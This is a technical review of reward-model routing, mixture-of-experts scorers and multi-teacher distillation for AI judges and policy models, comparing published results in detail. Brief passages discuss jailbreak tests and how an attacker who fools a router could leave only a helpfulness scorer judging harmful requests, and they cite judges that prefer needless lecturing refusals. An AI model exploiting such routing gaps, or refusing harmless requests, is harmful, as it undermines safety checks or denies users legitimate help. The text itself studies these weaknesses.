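| Small talk and text creation | 51.7% | 52.5% | 56.4% |
| All three | 52.0% | 51.5% | 54.8% |

Training one model on all three categories, instead of a specialist on each, lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 52.0% on roleplay, from 54.3% to 51.5% on small talk and from 58.1% to 54.8% on text creation. Guessing would score 50%, so even the specialists had learned little. The pooled model lost about 70% of the specialist's lead over guessing on roleplay, 65% on small talk and 41% on text creation. Text creation may have lost the smallest share because it makes up nearly half of the three categories' data.

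Quan combined the categories at full size, so the pooled model had all the data each specialist had, plus data from the other categories. A shortage of examples therefore can't explain the losses.

Chance is harder to rule out, because the paper gives neither error bars nor test set sizes. With 400 test pairs, each accuracy would have a standard error of 2.5 points, nearly as large as the loss on small talk. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because adding other categories lowered accuracy in all nine cases, and adding both always lowered it most. Still, a model trained only on small talk did slightly better on roleplay than the pooled model, which was trained on all the roleplay data.

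Quan's later results also suggest a much smaller loss from pooling. One model trained on the whole dataset, which adds questions of fact and opinion and some miscellaneous prompts, scored 58.2% overall. The scores for separate categories appear to come from specialist models, and those scores average 58.3% when weighted by category size. With two larger base models, the gap is 0.2 points or less. Perhaps the extra categories helped the pooled model, or the first experiment trained its pooled models poorly. Either way, the first table alone is weak evidence that a developer needs a router.

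### From a prompt to one score

DMoERM has two layers. The outer layer chooses a category, and the inner layer combines several judgements of the response:

1. A small classifier assigns the prompt to text creation, roleplay, factual questions, questions of opinion or small talk. Only that category's scorer then runs.
2. Each category has its own base model, trained on 60% of that category's comparisons.
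3. Five or six experts per category build on this base model, each with a small set of extra weights (an adapter) that learns one quality. The roleplay experts cover qualities such as empathy and richness of content.
4. A small network takes the experts' internal representations, before they become scores, and turns them into a single number between 0 and 1. It trains on the remaining 40% of the comparisons.

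The labels for separate qualities came from Ernie Bot, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu. It compared each pair of responses twice, once in each order, and Quan kept only the pairs for which both results agreed.

The limits on the final score mean that one response can never lead another by more than 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula can never give a probability above 73%. That happens to be close to the 74% agreement between Quan's annotators, but it also stops the model from giving a probability near 100% in obvious cases.

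Quan compared the system with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. The ensembles combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

| Method | 1.8B base model | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 58.2% | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| Best ensemble | 62.6% | 63.6% | 65.1% |
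| Inner experts without the router | 67.0% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Full DMoERM | 70.7% | 72.1% | 73.2% |

The full system beat the best ensemble by about 8 points at every base model size, but most of its advantage doesn't come from routing. With the smallest base model, it led the single reward model by 12.5 points, and it still led by 8.8 without the router. The remaining 3.7 points can't be credited to routing alone, because the version without a router also used the same five qualities for every kind of conversation. Within roleplay, where the router isn't used, training the inner experts and combining them raised accuracy from 56% to 68%.

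Judging qualities separately also helped human annotators, whose agreement rose by about 5 points when they scored five qualities of a text before choosing the better one.

The inner experts were also trained on more labels. To control for this, Quan trained the version without a router on a sixth of the data, so the total number of labels matched. It scored 64.1% with the smallest base model, and its lead over the best ensemble shrank from 4.4 points to 1.5.

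Quan then used the scores to choose and train roleplay responses. In the final comparisons, people preferred DMoERM's results to those of the ensembles about 87% of the time when it picked the best of many responses, and 68% of the time after reinforcement learning. These tests cover only one category, so they are evidence for the inner experts but don't test the router.

### Weighting named qualities

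A router can combine several scores instead of choosing a single scorer. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presented ArmoRM, which scores every response on 19 named qualities and weights each one according to the prompt.

ArmoRM's 19 qualities come from eight datasets of ratings. Some datasets rate the same quality, such as helpfulness, but human annotators supplied one set of ratings and GPT-4 the other, following different instructions. ArmoRM has a separate output for each set, which keeps apart judgements that ordinary pooling would merge. An example rarely has ratings for all the qualities, so training skips the missing ones.

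A small network called a gate then reads the prompt and produces weights that are never negative and add up to one. The score is

R = Σ gᵢ(prompt) × (rᵢ − λᵢ × verbosity score),

where rᵢ is the rating for quality i and gᵢ is its weight. Most of the ratings rose with length, so Wang and colleagues chose each λᵢ to remove the correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

Suppose an answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a refusal gets 0.3 and 0.9. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.8 for a dangerous prompt, the refusal scores 0.78 and the answer 0.26. If it gives safety a weight of 0.1 for a maths question, the answer scores 0.82 and the refusal 0.36. The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so both responses to a prompt get the same weights.

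ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its underlying network. Accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on difficult chat and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. It's unclear how much the gate contributed, because the comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights and the new layers were trained on a large amount of separate data.

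### Mixing experts when annotators differ

The qualities in ArmoRM have names because the datasets rate them separately. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only overall preferences, from many people who compared pairs of short recordings of simulated robots. Its reward model has four experts, which share the layers that process the robot's states and actions. A router summarises the whole recording and gives each expert a weight, and the final score is the weighted average of the experts' scores. The loss penalises unequal use of the experts; without this penalty, a single expert took over.

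With one expert, PrefMoE is identical to the earlier PrefMMT, which serves as the baseline. Policies trained on PrefMoE's scores did better on average than those trained on PrefMMT's in walking and running tasks (84.3 against 77.4) and in mazes (55.0 against 48.6). With a robot arm, PrefMoE's average success rate was close to PrefMMT's (74.6% against 73.4%), but PrefMMT was clearly better at opening a door (80.8% against 74.7%).

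The number of annotators mattered more. With labels from 10 people, the two models did about equally well on the walking and running tasks. When the same number of labels came from 100 people, PrefMoE led by about 7 points, mostly because the single-expert model got worse. This is good evidence that pooling more people's judgements can hurt an ordinary reward model.

This result is weaker evidence that the experts learned different people's preferences. The router's input doesn't identify who made each judgement, so the experts can specialise only by the type of recording. The experts also add parameters, and Yuan and colleagues didn't test a single-expert model of the same total size.

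An experiment on language-model reward models in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It compared a single scorer with two kinds of mixture, using the same training data and underlying network.

| Dataset | Single scorer | Ordinary mixture | Mixture with decisive routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit answers | 70.7% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| A collection of 700,000 comparisons | 83.5% | 84.8% | 83.8% |

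The ordinary mixture was the most accurate, but its router gave all the experts almost equal weight on the Reddit data, so its advantage there can't have come from matching prompts to experts. The other mixture had extra loss terms that made its router favour one expert at a time and made the experts differ, but these terms lowered accuracy. On broad categories such as academic questions, the best expert for a prompt often didn't get the largest weight.

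Distinct experts did help with unfamiliar preferences. Wang, Mu and colleagues adjusted only the routers, using 50 examples of each new preference. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1% with the distinct experts and by 9.6 points to 53.5% with the ordinary ones.

Routing weights can also mislead a developer about what the experts do, because they show which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges the responses, as the same team points out in *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026). When the team trained a mixture without the extra terms, its experts learned nearly identical preferences.

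To adapt to people as well as topics, a router needs information about the people. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) first trains several scorers on pooled preferences, then adjusts the router using a small number of choices with added context, such as a user's instructions. Scorers that better predict those choices gain weight. Suppose two scorers start with equal weights, and one assigns a probability of 0.8 to a user's choice while the other assigns 0.3. The simplest version of the update multiplies each weight by the scorer's probability, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, giving 0.73 and 0.27.

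### One expert per prompt or one per token

If prompts fall into clear categories, a plain classifier may be enough to route them. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with experts that answer questions instead of scoring responses. They trained a separate adapter for each of five tasks: school maths, science questions, medical questions, reading comprehension and grammar. Prompt-level routing picks one adapter for the whole input, while token-level routing can switch at every token.

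The prompt classifier, a small language model trained on at most 1,000 examples per task, identified the task correctly 99.7% of the time. With a 3-billion-parameter base model, prompt-level routing averaged 72.8% across the five tasks, compared with 72.1% for token-level routing. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 79.9% and 79.8%. Prompt-level routing also matched the average of the five specialists at both sizes, so it lost almost no performance on these clean prompts.

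Molavi and colleagues then put a maths problem and a yes-or-no reading question into the same prompt. The classifier had recognised both tasks perfectly when they came separately, but now it had to pick one expert for both.

| Routing | Maths part | Reading part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert per prompt | 61.6% | 63.9% | 62.8% |
| One expert per token | 59.0% | 73.0% | 66.0% |

Token-level routing scored 9 points higher on the reading question but slightly lower on the maths. Both methods scored far lower than they did on single tasks, and neither had trained on combined prompts. The equivalent for a reward model is a request that needs two kinds of judgement, such as a story that must include a correct calculation. A single-category router would leave one of them out, whereas a gate like ArmoRM's could give weight to both.

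### What routing costs

Separate experts each have less data to learn from, as do separate models for groups of annotators. In Quan's test with a sixth of the data, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 58.2% to 54.8%, a loss about as large as those from pooling in the first experiment. ArmoRM and PrefMoE limit the problem by sharing most of the network and separating only the later layers.

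Training and running more models also takes more processor time and money. Each category in DMoERM took about 80 hours of processor time, roughly eight times as much as one ordinary reward model, and the labels from Ernie Bot cost about $3,000. Distilling the specialists into one judge, trained on their verdicts, would at least avoid running a router and several scorers afterwards.

An expert may do little better than guessing on prompts misrouted to it. On text creation, Quan's roleplay and small-talk specialists scored 50.05% on average. If misrouted prompts are otherwise typical, routing would have to be correct about 59% of the time to match the pooled model's 54.8% in that category. For roleplay and small talk, the required routing accuracy would be even lower. Ordinary mistakes by a classifier that is right 99% of the time therefore reduce scoring accuracy only slightly.

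Safety is a harder case because people may disguise dangerous requests. In the earlier jailbreak test, the harmlessness specialist scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, and the helpfulness specialist did so in 52.4%. If the router sent a tenth of the prompts to the helpfulness specialist by mistake, the error rate would rise to about 8.6%, still well below the pooled model's 25.1%. But if someone found a reliable way to fool the router, only the helpfulness specialist would score the responses to their requests.

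A router can also become less accurate as the language model changes, because the new responses differ from the ones it trained on. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) starts with a router trained on records of which reward models judged past comparisons correctly, and keeps updating it while the language model trains. For each new comparison, the router draws a random estimate of how useful each reward model would be and runs only the model with the highest estimate. The estimates vary more for reward models with less evidence, so the router sometimes tries those models and learns from the results. Wu and Lu report better results than with the best single reward model, an ensemble or an earlier router that made one choice for a whole batch.

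Finally, separate scorers may not share a scale. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, found that two responses' scores typically differed by 4 to 10 in a model called Skywork and by 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM. ArmoRM's smaller gaps don't imply lower confidence, because its ratings lie between 0 and 1 and its training multiplied score differences by an adjustable factor that started at 100.

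An equal average of these two models' scores would almost always rank responses the same way Skywork does. The difference in scale also affects reinforcement learning, as it did for inflated scores. With the same penalty strength of 0.5, a score gap of 5 between two initially equally likely responses would make the better one about 22,000 times as likely as the other, while a gap of 0.05 would make it only 1.1 times as likely.

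Wang and colleagues rescaled all of ArmoRM's ratings to run from 0 to 1, but a 0.7 from a strict judge still isn't equivalent to a 0.7 from a lenient one. Wu and Lu avoid the problem by passing on only which response won. MiCRo averages the scorers' probabilities instead of their raw scores, so no scorer can dominate the average just because its raw scores are large, although an overconfident one still has too much influence.

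## AI judges trained on maths, code and safety comparisons

Su and colleagues trained three specialist AI judges, one each on comparisons of maths, code and safety responses, and a fourth judge on all the comparisons together. The fourth judge mostly did worse than the specialists, so they used the specialists to train a single judge to replace it.

### Rewarding the right verdict

These judges are generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The training data contain the correct verdicts but no example reasoning to copy, so Su and colleagues trained the judges with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task.

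The model writes a group of judgements on one pair of responses. Each judgement earns a reward for reaching the right verdict in the required format, and the method computes

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes every token of a judgement more likely if the judgement's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and six of eight judgements of a pair are right. Each right judgement then has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

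Researchers call such a reward sparse because a judgement thousands of tokens long receives a single number. A judge choosing between only two verdicts can also be right by luck, and training then reinforces its bad reasoning.

The data contained 74,086 comparisons: 25,000 in maths, 24,201 in code and 24,885 in safety. The safety pairs covered both harmful answers and needless refusals. Because the three domains had similar numbers of examples, imbalance is an unlikely cause of trouble. Contradictory labels are also an unlikely cause, because although the judges' input did not include a pair's domain, the prompt usually makes it obvious.

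Both base models had 7 billion parameters. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, and the other was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model.

### Specialists against one mixed judge

Su and colleagues tested the judges on eight public benchmarks, which they divided by domain into 16 subsets. The specialist columns combine results from three models, each judging only its own domain.

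| Benchmark | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, specialists | Qwen, mixed | DeepSeek, untrained | DeepSeek, specialists | DeepSeek, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 65.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| RewardBench | 77.2 | 92.0 | 89.1 | 81.8 | 91.7 | 89.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.8 | 73.8 | 61.6 | 45.3 | 70.6 | 68.6 |
| JudgeBench | 57.9 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 58.6 | 75.4 | 69.0 |
| RMB, pairs | 77.7 | 82.5 | 77.4 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 71.4 |
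| RMB, best of several | 59.7 | 70.6 | 62.0 | 44.6 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 65.9 |
| Themis (code) | 67.7 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 58.9 | 71.0 | 68.9 |
| Average of 16 subsets | 66.3 | 77.4 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 75.1 | 72.7 |

With the Qwen base, mixing the domains lowered scores by 6.0 points on average, more than half the specialists' gain from training. With the DeepSeek base, the drop was 2.4 points.

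The two largest gaps need careful interpretation. On RewardBench 2, a judge gets credit only if it prefers the best response to each of three alternatives. If its errors were independent, scores of 73.8% and 61.6% would correspond to about 90% and 85% on single comparisons, so the test's format magnifies the difference. JudgeBench has only 163 questions in these domains, 90 in maths and 73 in code. The mixed Qwen judge got 14 fewer right than the specialist in maths and 6 fewer in code. Compared with the untrained model, it got 6 more right in maths and 5 fewer in code, so their overall scores match.

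A larger test gives firmer evidence of harm from mixed training. On RMB's 7,064 safety comparisons, the Qwen model scored 78.4% before any training, 79.0% as a safety specialist and 72.2% after mixed training. But with the DeepSeek base, the mixed judge scored slightly higher than the safety specialist on the same test, 67.3% to 66.2%.

*JudgePanel* (2026) compares many models trained to judge with many general models and finds that the trained judges are not consistently better. On JudgeBench, for example, a 27-billion-parameter trained judge scored 56.5% and a general 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 63.1%, though their difference in size makes this pair a poor test of the effect of training.

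### Adding one domain at a time

To see which domains interfere, Su and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model on maths, then on maths and code, and then on all three. Each figure below is an average over four benchmark subsets. (Differences in the text come from the unrounded figures.)

| Training data | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Maths | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
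| Maths and code | 84.7 | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Maths, code and safety | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Separate specialists | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |

Adding code comparisons to the maths training raised the judge's accuracy on maths by 0.8 points. Training on maths alone had already raised its accuracy on code by more than 5 points. Adding safety comparisons then cut maths accuracy by 2.96 points, which Su and colleagues attribute to conflicting standards of judgement. If so, it is unclear why the same step raised code accuracy by 1.3 points.

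In the table, the maths specialist scored 86.9%, while a model trained on maths alone with the mixed-training recipe scored 83.9%. Neither saw another domain, so mixing can't account for about 3 of the 5 points between the specialist and the full mixed judge. The paper doesn't explain this 3-point gap, which could reflect training settings or variation between runs.

### Specialists that grade every token

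The remedy, RM-OPD, uses on-policy distillation. In distillation, one model learns from another's output or probabilities. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it has written itself, and so gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a specialist on each domain with GRPO.
2. Start a student from the same base model and give it equal numbers of maths, code and safety comparisons.
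3. Have the student write eight judgements of each pair.
4. Pass each judgement to the specialist for that domain, which calculates how likely it would have been to write each token.
5. Give each token the advantage log q − log p, where q is the specialist's probability for it and p is the student's.
6. Multiply the advantages by a weight for the domain, update the student and repeat with new judgements.

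If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the advantage is log 3, or 1.10, and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it only 0.02, the advantage is −2.30, and training makes the token less likely. Each token has its own advantage, so a judgement of 4,000 tokens provides 4,000 signals instead of one.

During grading, the specialist also reads a list of criteria that the student never sees. For maths, the list includes solving the problem before comparing the answers. For safety, it includes treating the refusal of a harmless request as a failure. The student learns to judge as if it had read the lists. The lists raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, with the largest gain on safety, and lengthened the average judgement from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

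The student's training doesn't use the correct verdicts. Su and colleagues acknowledge that when a specialist is confidently wrong, the student learns the mistake. The method also needs the specialist's token probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models, and both models have to split text into tokens the same way.

### Equal prompts, unequal tokens

The student saw equal numbers of prompts from each domain, but its maths judgements were much longer. Because the training loss averages over tokens, maths counted for 63% of it. Reweighting corrects this with

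weight of a domain = target share / actual share of tokens.

With a target of one third for each domain, the figures for the DeepSeek student are:

| Domain | Share of tokens | Weight | Accuracy without weights | Accuracy with weights | Mixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 63.3% | 0.53 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 81.8 |
| Code | 22.0% | 1.52 | 70.4 | 73.9 | 71.8 |
| Safety | 14.8% | 2.26 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 75.2 |

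(The weights here apply the formula to the overall token shares. In training, Su and colleagues recalculated them for each small batch.)

Without reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, while maths gained almost nothing from its extra share. The student judged code less accurately than the ordinary mixed judge. However, much of the loss on code came from seven JudgeBench questions, and the average loss on the other three code tests was 1.4 points.

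### Gradient conflict or sparse reward?

Su and colleagues attribute the mixed judge's weakness to conflicting gradients between domains and to sparse rewards, since a single reward for each judgement provides too little guidance. They didn't measure any gradients, though, and sparse rewards alone can't explain the gap because the specialists learned from the same kind of reward.

Sparse rewards could still make mixing more harmful. *SMOPD* (2026) describes a model that learned to use software tools from one reward for accuracy and another for correct formatting. In most groups of responses, every response got the same formatting score, so the formatting reward gave little guidance and the accuracy reward outweighed it. Training a specialist model on each reward and then merging the specialists recovered the lost signal. A judge trained on mixed domains could have the same problem if its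 verdicts in one domain were nearly always unanimous, but Su and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

The domain-by-domain results offer a partial test of whether sparse rewards were the whole problem. When maths was the only domain, a student model trained with token-by-token feedback scored 84.1% on maths, barely above the 83.9% from verdict rewards. The lead grew to 2.3 points with two domains and 4.3 with three. If sparse rewards were the whole problem, the lead should have been large with one domain too. Reweighting can't explain the growing lead, because it made almost no difference to maths.

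But this doesn't establish gradient conflict, because adding safety also reduced maths from half of the training prompts to about a third. Richer feedback may let a student learn from fewer maths examples, in which case it would help more as the share of maths fell. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) offers some evidence that richer feedback helps. On subjective tasks, judges that received feedback at each token did better than judges trained on verdicts alone. That feedback also named the decisive criterion, so it was more informative as well as denser.

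The student's lead over the mixed judge could also come mainly from the two additions to basic distillation. Reweighting added 1.9 points on average and the criteria added 1.7, while the whole lead was 3.3. If the two effects add up, a student without either would do no better than the mixed judge. Su and colleagues removed them only one at a time, and didn't try adding them to the mixed judge.

### Where the student beat its teachers

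With the DeepSeek base, the student averaged 76.1% over all 16 subsets, ahead of the specialists' 75.1%. The advantage came mainly from safety. On RewardBench 2's safety questions, the student scored 70.2%, compared with 62.4% for the safety specialist. With the Qwen base, the student averaged 75.4%, well above the mixed judge's 71.5% but below the specialists' 77.4%. It scored 73.9% on RMB's safety pairs, still worse than the untrained model.

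A student can surpass a teacher if training on other domains improves its general reasoning. Here the criteria could also explain the result, because the specialists read them while teaching but not while taking the tests. Without the criteria, the DeepSeek student would have averaged about 77.8% on the 12 subsets used for these comparisons, below the specialists' 79.1%.

Su and colleagues also tested writing and chat, which none of the judges had trained on. Neither the mixed judge nor the student was consistently better on creative writing. The mixed judge did better at comparing pairs of responses, 67.7% to 65.0%, but the student did better by 5.3 points at finding the best of several. The student also did better by 2.8 points on ordinary chat, where the mixed judge did worse than the untrained model.

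The paper includes one example from each domain, chosen to illustrate the differences. When a user asked for the best way of "destroying" a chess opponent, the mixed judge preferred a refusal with a lecture on sportsmanship, while the student preferred the response with chess advice. In the code example, the student found a bug that the mixed judge had missed, but its reasoning also wrongly claimed that the faulty program would work on a particular input. Token-by-token grading trains a student to write as its specialist would, without checking that each step is true.

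### Distilling models that do the tasks

Developers already use this method to train models that do tasks rather than judge them. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the large models trained with several teachers. Three other 2026 papers help show when the method works.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined specialists in maths, instruction following and software engineering, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and replaced software engineering with code. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters in the same three skills as *Open-MOPD*.

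The table shows how much of the specialists' improvement each method transferred to a single model. Merging adds each specialist's parameter changes to the starting model and requires no further training.

| Experiment | Mixed training | Merging | Distillation | Distillation with balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges, DeepSeek base | 79% | – | 89% | 103% |
| Qwen, 30B | 88% | 86% | 94% | – |
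| SmolLM3, 3B | 49% | 72% | 36% | 83% |
| Qwen, 9B | – | 74% | 27% | 53% |

(The 30B figures average the percentages for each domain. The others come from average scores.)

With SmolLM3, distillation did worse than mixed training until Gao and colleagues balanced the domains. Merging also beat unbalanced distillation in both small-model experiments that compared them. Distillation's success with the 30B model is less clear than it looks, because more than 60% of its lead over mixed training comes from software engineering. It scored 50.4% there and mixed training scored 48.8%, a difference of eight problems out of 500, each attempted once.

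To test whether their three teachers contradicted one another, Gao and colleagues had all of them score every token the student wrote. The teachers differed by more than a factor of 2.7 on only 0.62% of tokens, and leaving out the most disputed tokens made the student worse. This is good evidence that contradictions between teachers weren't the main problem. It doesn't rule out gradient conflict, because an update based on a maths answer can still change how the model writes code.

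Uneven token shares were a much larger problem. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of all prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, because their answers averaged 409 tokens, while maths and code answers averaged about 10,500. Reaching an equal share of tokens by adding prompts would have required nearly 34 times as many instruction-following prompts. Gao and colleagues instead gave each instruction-following token a weight of about 33, which raised the average score from 28.1 to 29.2.

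Giving more weight to whichever domain still differed most from its teacher then raised the average to 29.9. The opposite rule, which favoured the domains closest to their teachers, made training collapse. As the student approached its instruction-following teacher, the feedback shrank, so the rule increased that domain's weight and sped up its progress further. The complete method reached 31.2 with a larger batch of answers and feedback recalculated before each update. The batch change alone had raised ordinary distillation by 1.2 points, so not all of the final improvement comes from balancing.

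Li and colleagues had the reverse problem with the same kind of data. Instruction following supplied 94% of their 4-billion-parameter student's gradient at the start of training, and its mathematics performance suffered. Their loss averages within each response and then across responses, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. The instruction-following specialist also gave more variable feedback, with advantages 2.3 to 4.4 times as spread out as in the whole batch.

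Their remedy multiplies each domain's feedback by

spread of all feedback / spread of that domain's feedback,

within limits of 0.25 and 4. In most batches, instruction following got the lowest permitted weight. This improved average scores by 1.2 to 2.4 points in the main tests. Fixed weights near the measured values worked about as well for the two larger models.

A developer therefore can't copy domain weights from one project to another. Gao and colleagues had to increase the weight on instruction following more than thirtyfold, while Li and colleagues had to cut it by three-quarters. The right correction depends on how the loss averages over tokens and how strong each teacher's feedback is, both of which a developer can measure before training.

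The choice of teacher matters too. Ma and colleagues replaced their maths specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen model that didn't share the student's starting point. The student's score on one maths competition fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, and to below 1% with a different version of the loss. The outside teacher gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so most of the feedback discouraged the student's answers without showing it a better one it could produce.

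### What the second stage costs

Su and colleagues don't report how much computation each method used. Their three specialists together trained on the same comparisons as the mixed judge, and training the student took additional computation. The student's training settings allow up to 1,000 steps with 1,024 judgements each, so the specialists could have to grade about a million judgements.

Ma and colleagues provide a better comparison of how much training distillation and mixed training need. Their specialists needed about 500,000 training samples in total, roughly as many as mixed training. The student then matched its teachers after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering. They call distillation much more sample-efficient, which is true of training the student, but training both the specialists and the student takes more than mixed training. Grading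 added almost no time because the teachers graded while the student wrote other answers, though running the teachers still required processors.

Very large teacher models are hard to store. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialist teachers with 250 billion parameters each, too many to keep on the main processors at once. The developers stored them in ordinary memory and loaded each one as needed. Each answer goes to only one teacher, so the amount of grading doesn't grow with the number of teachers.

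Some developers may be able to shorten or skip the second stage. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges the specialists first and trains the student from the merged model. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calculates the combined model directly, one layer at a time, from a few hundred of the specialists' answers. This method works for specialists that share a base model, and the combined model was more accurate on average than either of the two specialists.

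A fair test of pooling would also give the mixed judge the extra computation. When *Maco-RL* compared a mixed agent with three specialists using similar amounts of computation, the mixed agent averaged 68.4% and the specialists 64.3%. No one has reported such a comparison for the maths, code and safety judges, so part of the student's advantage may come from its additional training.

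## One language model trained on rewards for maths, chat and other skills

The judges in the previous section only chose the better of two responses. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to the model that writes the responses, and they usually want one model that can solve equations, write programs and hold a conversation. In mixed training, each batch contains prompts from several domains, and each response gets a reward from the scorer for its domain. A program can check a maths answer, or whether a reply avoids commas as instructed. Open-ended chat has no such check, so a reward model or an AI judge supplies the reward.

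Competition for shared parameters is the most likely cause of any harm from training on the domains together. As with the judges, contradictory labels and unbalanced data are unlikely causes, because a maths prompt never goes to the chat scorer and most researchers give the domains similar numbers of prompts.

### Six comparisons with specialists

Papers from 2026 disagree about how much harm mixing does. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on maths and chat did worse than both specialists. It still did worse than the maths specialist when maths made up 90% of the data. *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found clear gaps in maths, chat and instruction following, and a smaller one in code. But *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports little interference and a net gain.

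Three more papers include the same comparison, though each has a different main question. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is about the order of training, *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) is about how to restore a lost skill, and *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) is about how to protect existing skills. The last column below gives the mixed model's score minus the specialist's, in points.

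| Study | Base model | Rewards | Data | Mixed minus specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Checkable for maths, reward model for chat | Two passes through each domain for both models | Maths −2.4, chat −9.9 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Checkable, except chat | About 7,500 examples per domain | Clear losses in maths, chat and instruction following, smaller in code |
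| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Checkable, except chat | 8,000 prompts per domain | Maths −1.6, chat −1.8, instruction following −2.7 |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Checkable, except creative writing | 5,120 examples per domain | Maths −2.0, code −4.1, question answering −1.2, creative writing +0.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | All checkable | 5,000 problems per domain | Maths −2.3, science +1.7, logic +7.2 |
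| *To Mix or To Merge* | Qwen3-4B-Base, after fine-tuning on 14 million examples | All checkable | 400 steps per specialist, 1,000 for the mixed model | Maths +3.3, code −2.0, science +0.4, instruction following +2.1, tool use +1.6 |

Two of the measured differences are large, and the rest are between about −4 and +3 points. The papers' conclusions differ more than their numbers do.

### What could explain the split

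The 9.9-point loss on chat comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The chat specialist scored 57.2% on it and the mixed model 26.2%. The mixed model was 2.4 points ahead on one of the other two chat tests and 1.0 behind on the other. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third domain, plain mixing scored 49.3 on chat, slightly above the chat specialist's 47.9. A lasting conflict between maths and chat would be unlikely to disappear when a third domain was added, so the AlpacaEval result may have been a quirk of one training run.

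Their maths result is also weaker than the 90% figure makes it seem. Maths scores rose steadily with the share of maths data, from 58.9 for a model trained on equal shares towards the specialist's 61.3. The gap at 90% maths must therefore have been less than 2.4 points. More than half of the gap at equal shares comes from a competition with only 30 problems, where the two models differ by little more than one problem. The specialist's score also fell from 61.3 to 60.3 when it trained for twice as long.

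The evidence for a net gain has a similar weakness. *To Mix or To Merge* compares the mixed model with the maths specialist on the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, a US maths competition, using 64 attempts per problem. The paper counts 16 problems on which mixing helped, 11 on which it hurt and 3 ties, though the success rates it lists give 12, 9 and 9. Mixing helped on more problems than it hurt by either count, but the overall gain of 3 points depends on three problems, where success rates rose by 41 to 50 points. On the other 27, the mixed model did slightly worse on average.

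The mixed model may also have done better in that experiment because it trained for longer. It trained for 1,000 steps, two and a half times as many as any specialist, with the same number of prompts per step. If the mixture drew on each dataset in proportion to its size, only about 250 steps' worth of those prompts were maths, compared with 400 for the maths specialist. Training on other domains evidently made up for the missing maths problems. But the experiment doesn't show whether a maths specialist trained for 1,000 steps would have done as well, which matters to a developer who cares only about maths.

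The papers' results split most closely by type of reward. Both papers that used only checkable rewards found a net gain from mixing, while the four that included chat or creative writing found mostly losses. One possible reason, suggested by Cai and colleagues, is that maths training tends to make a model's word choice more predictable, while chat training tends to make it more varied. But open-ended rewards can't be the whole explanation. When Ding and colleagues trained one model on several domains in turn, training on question answering, which has checkable answers, harmed maths performance three times as much as training on creative writing did.

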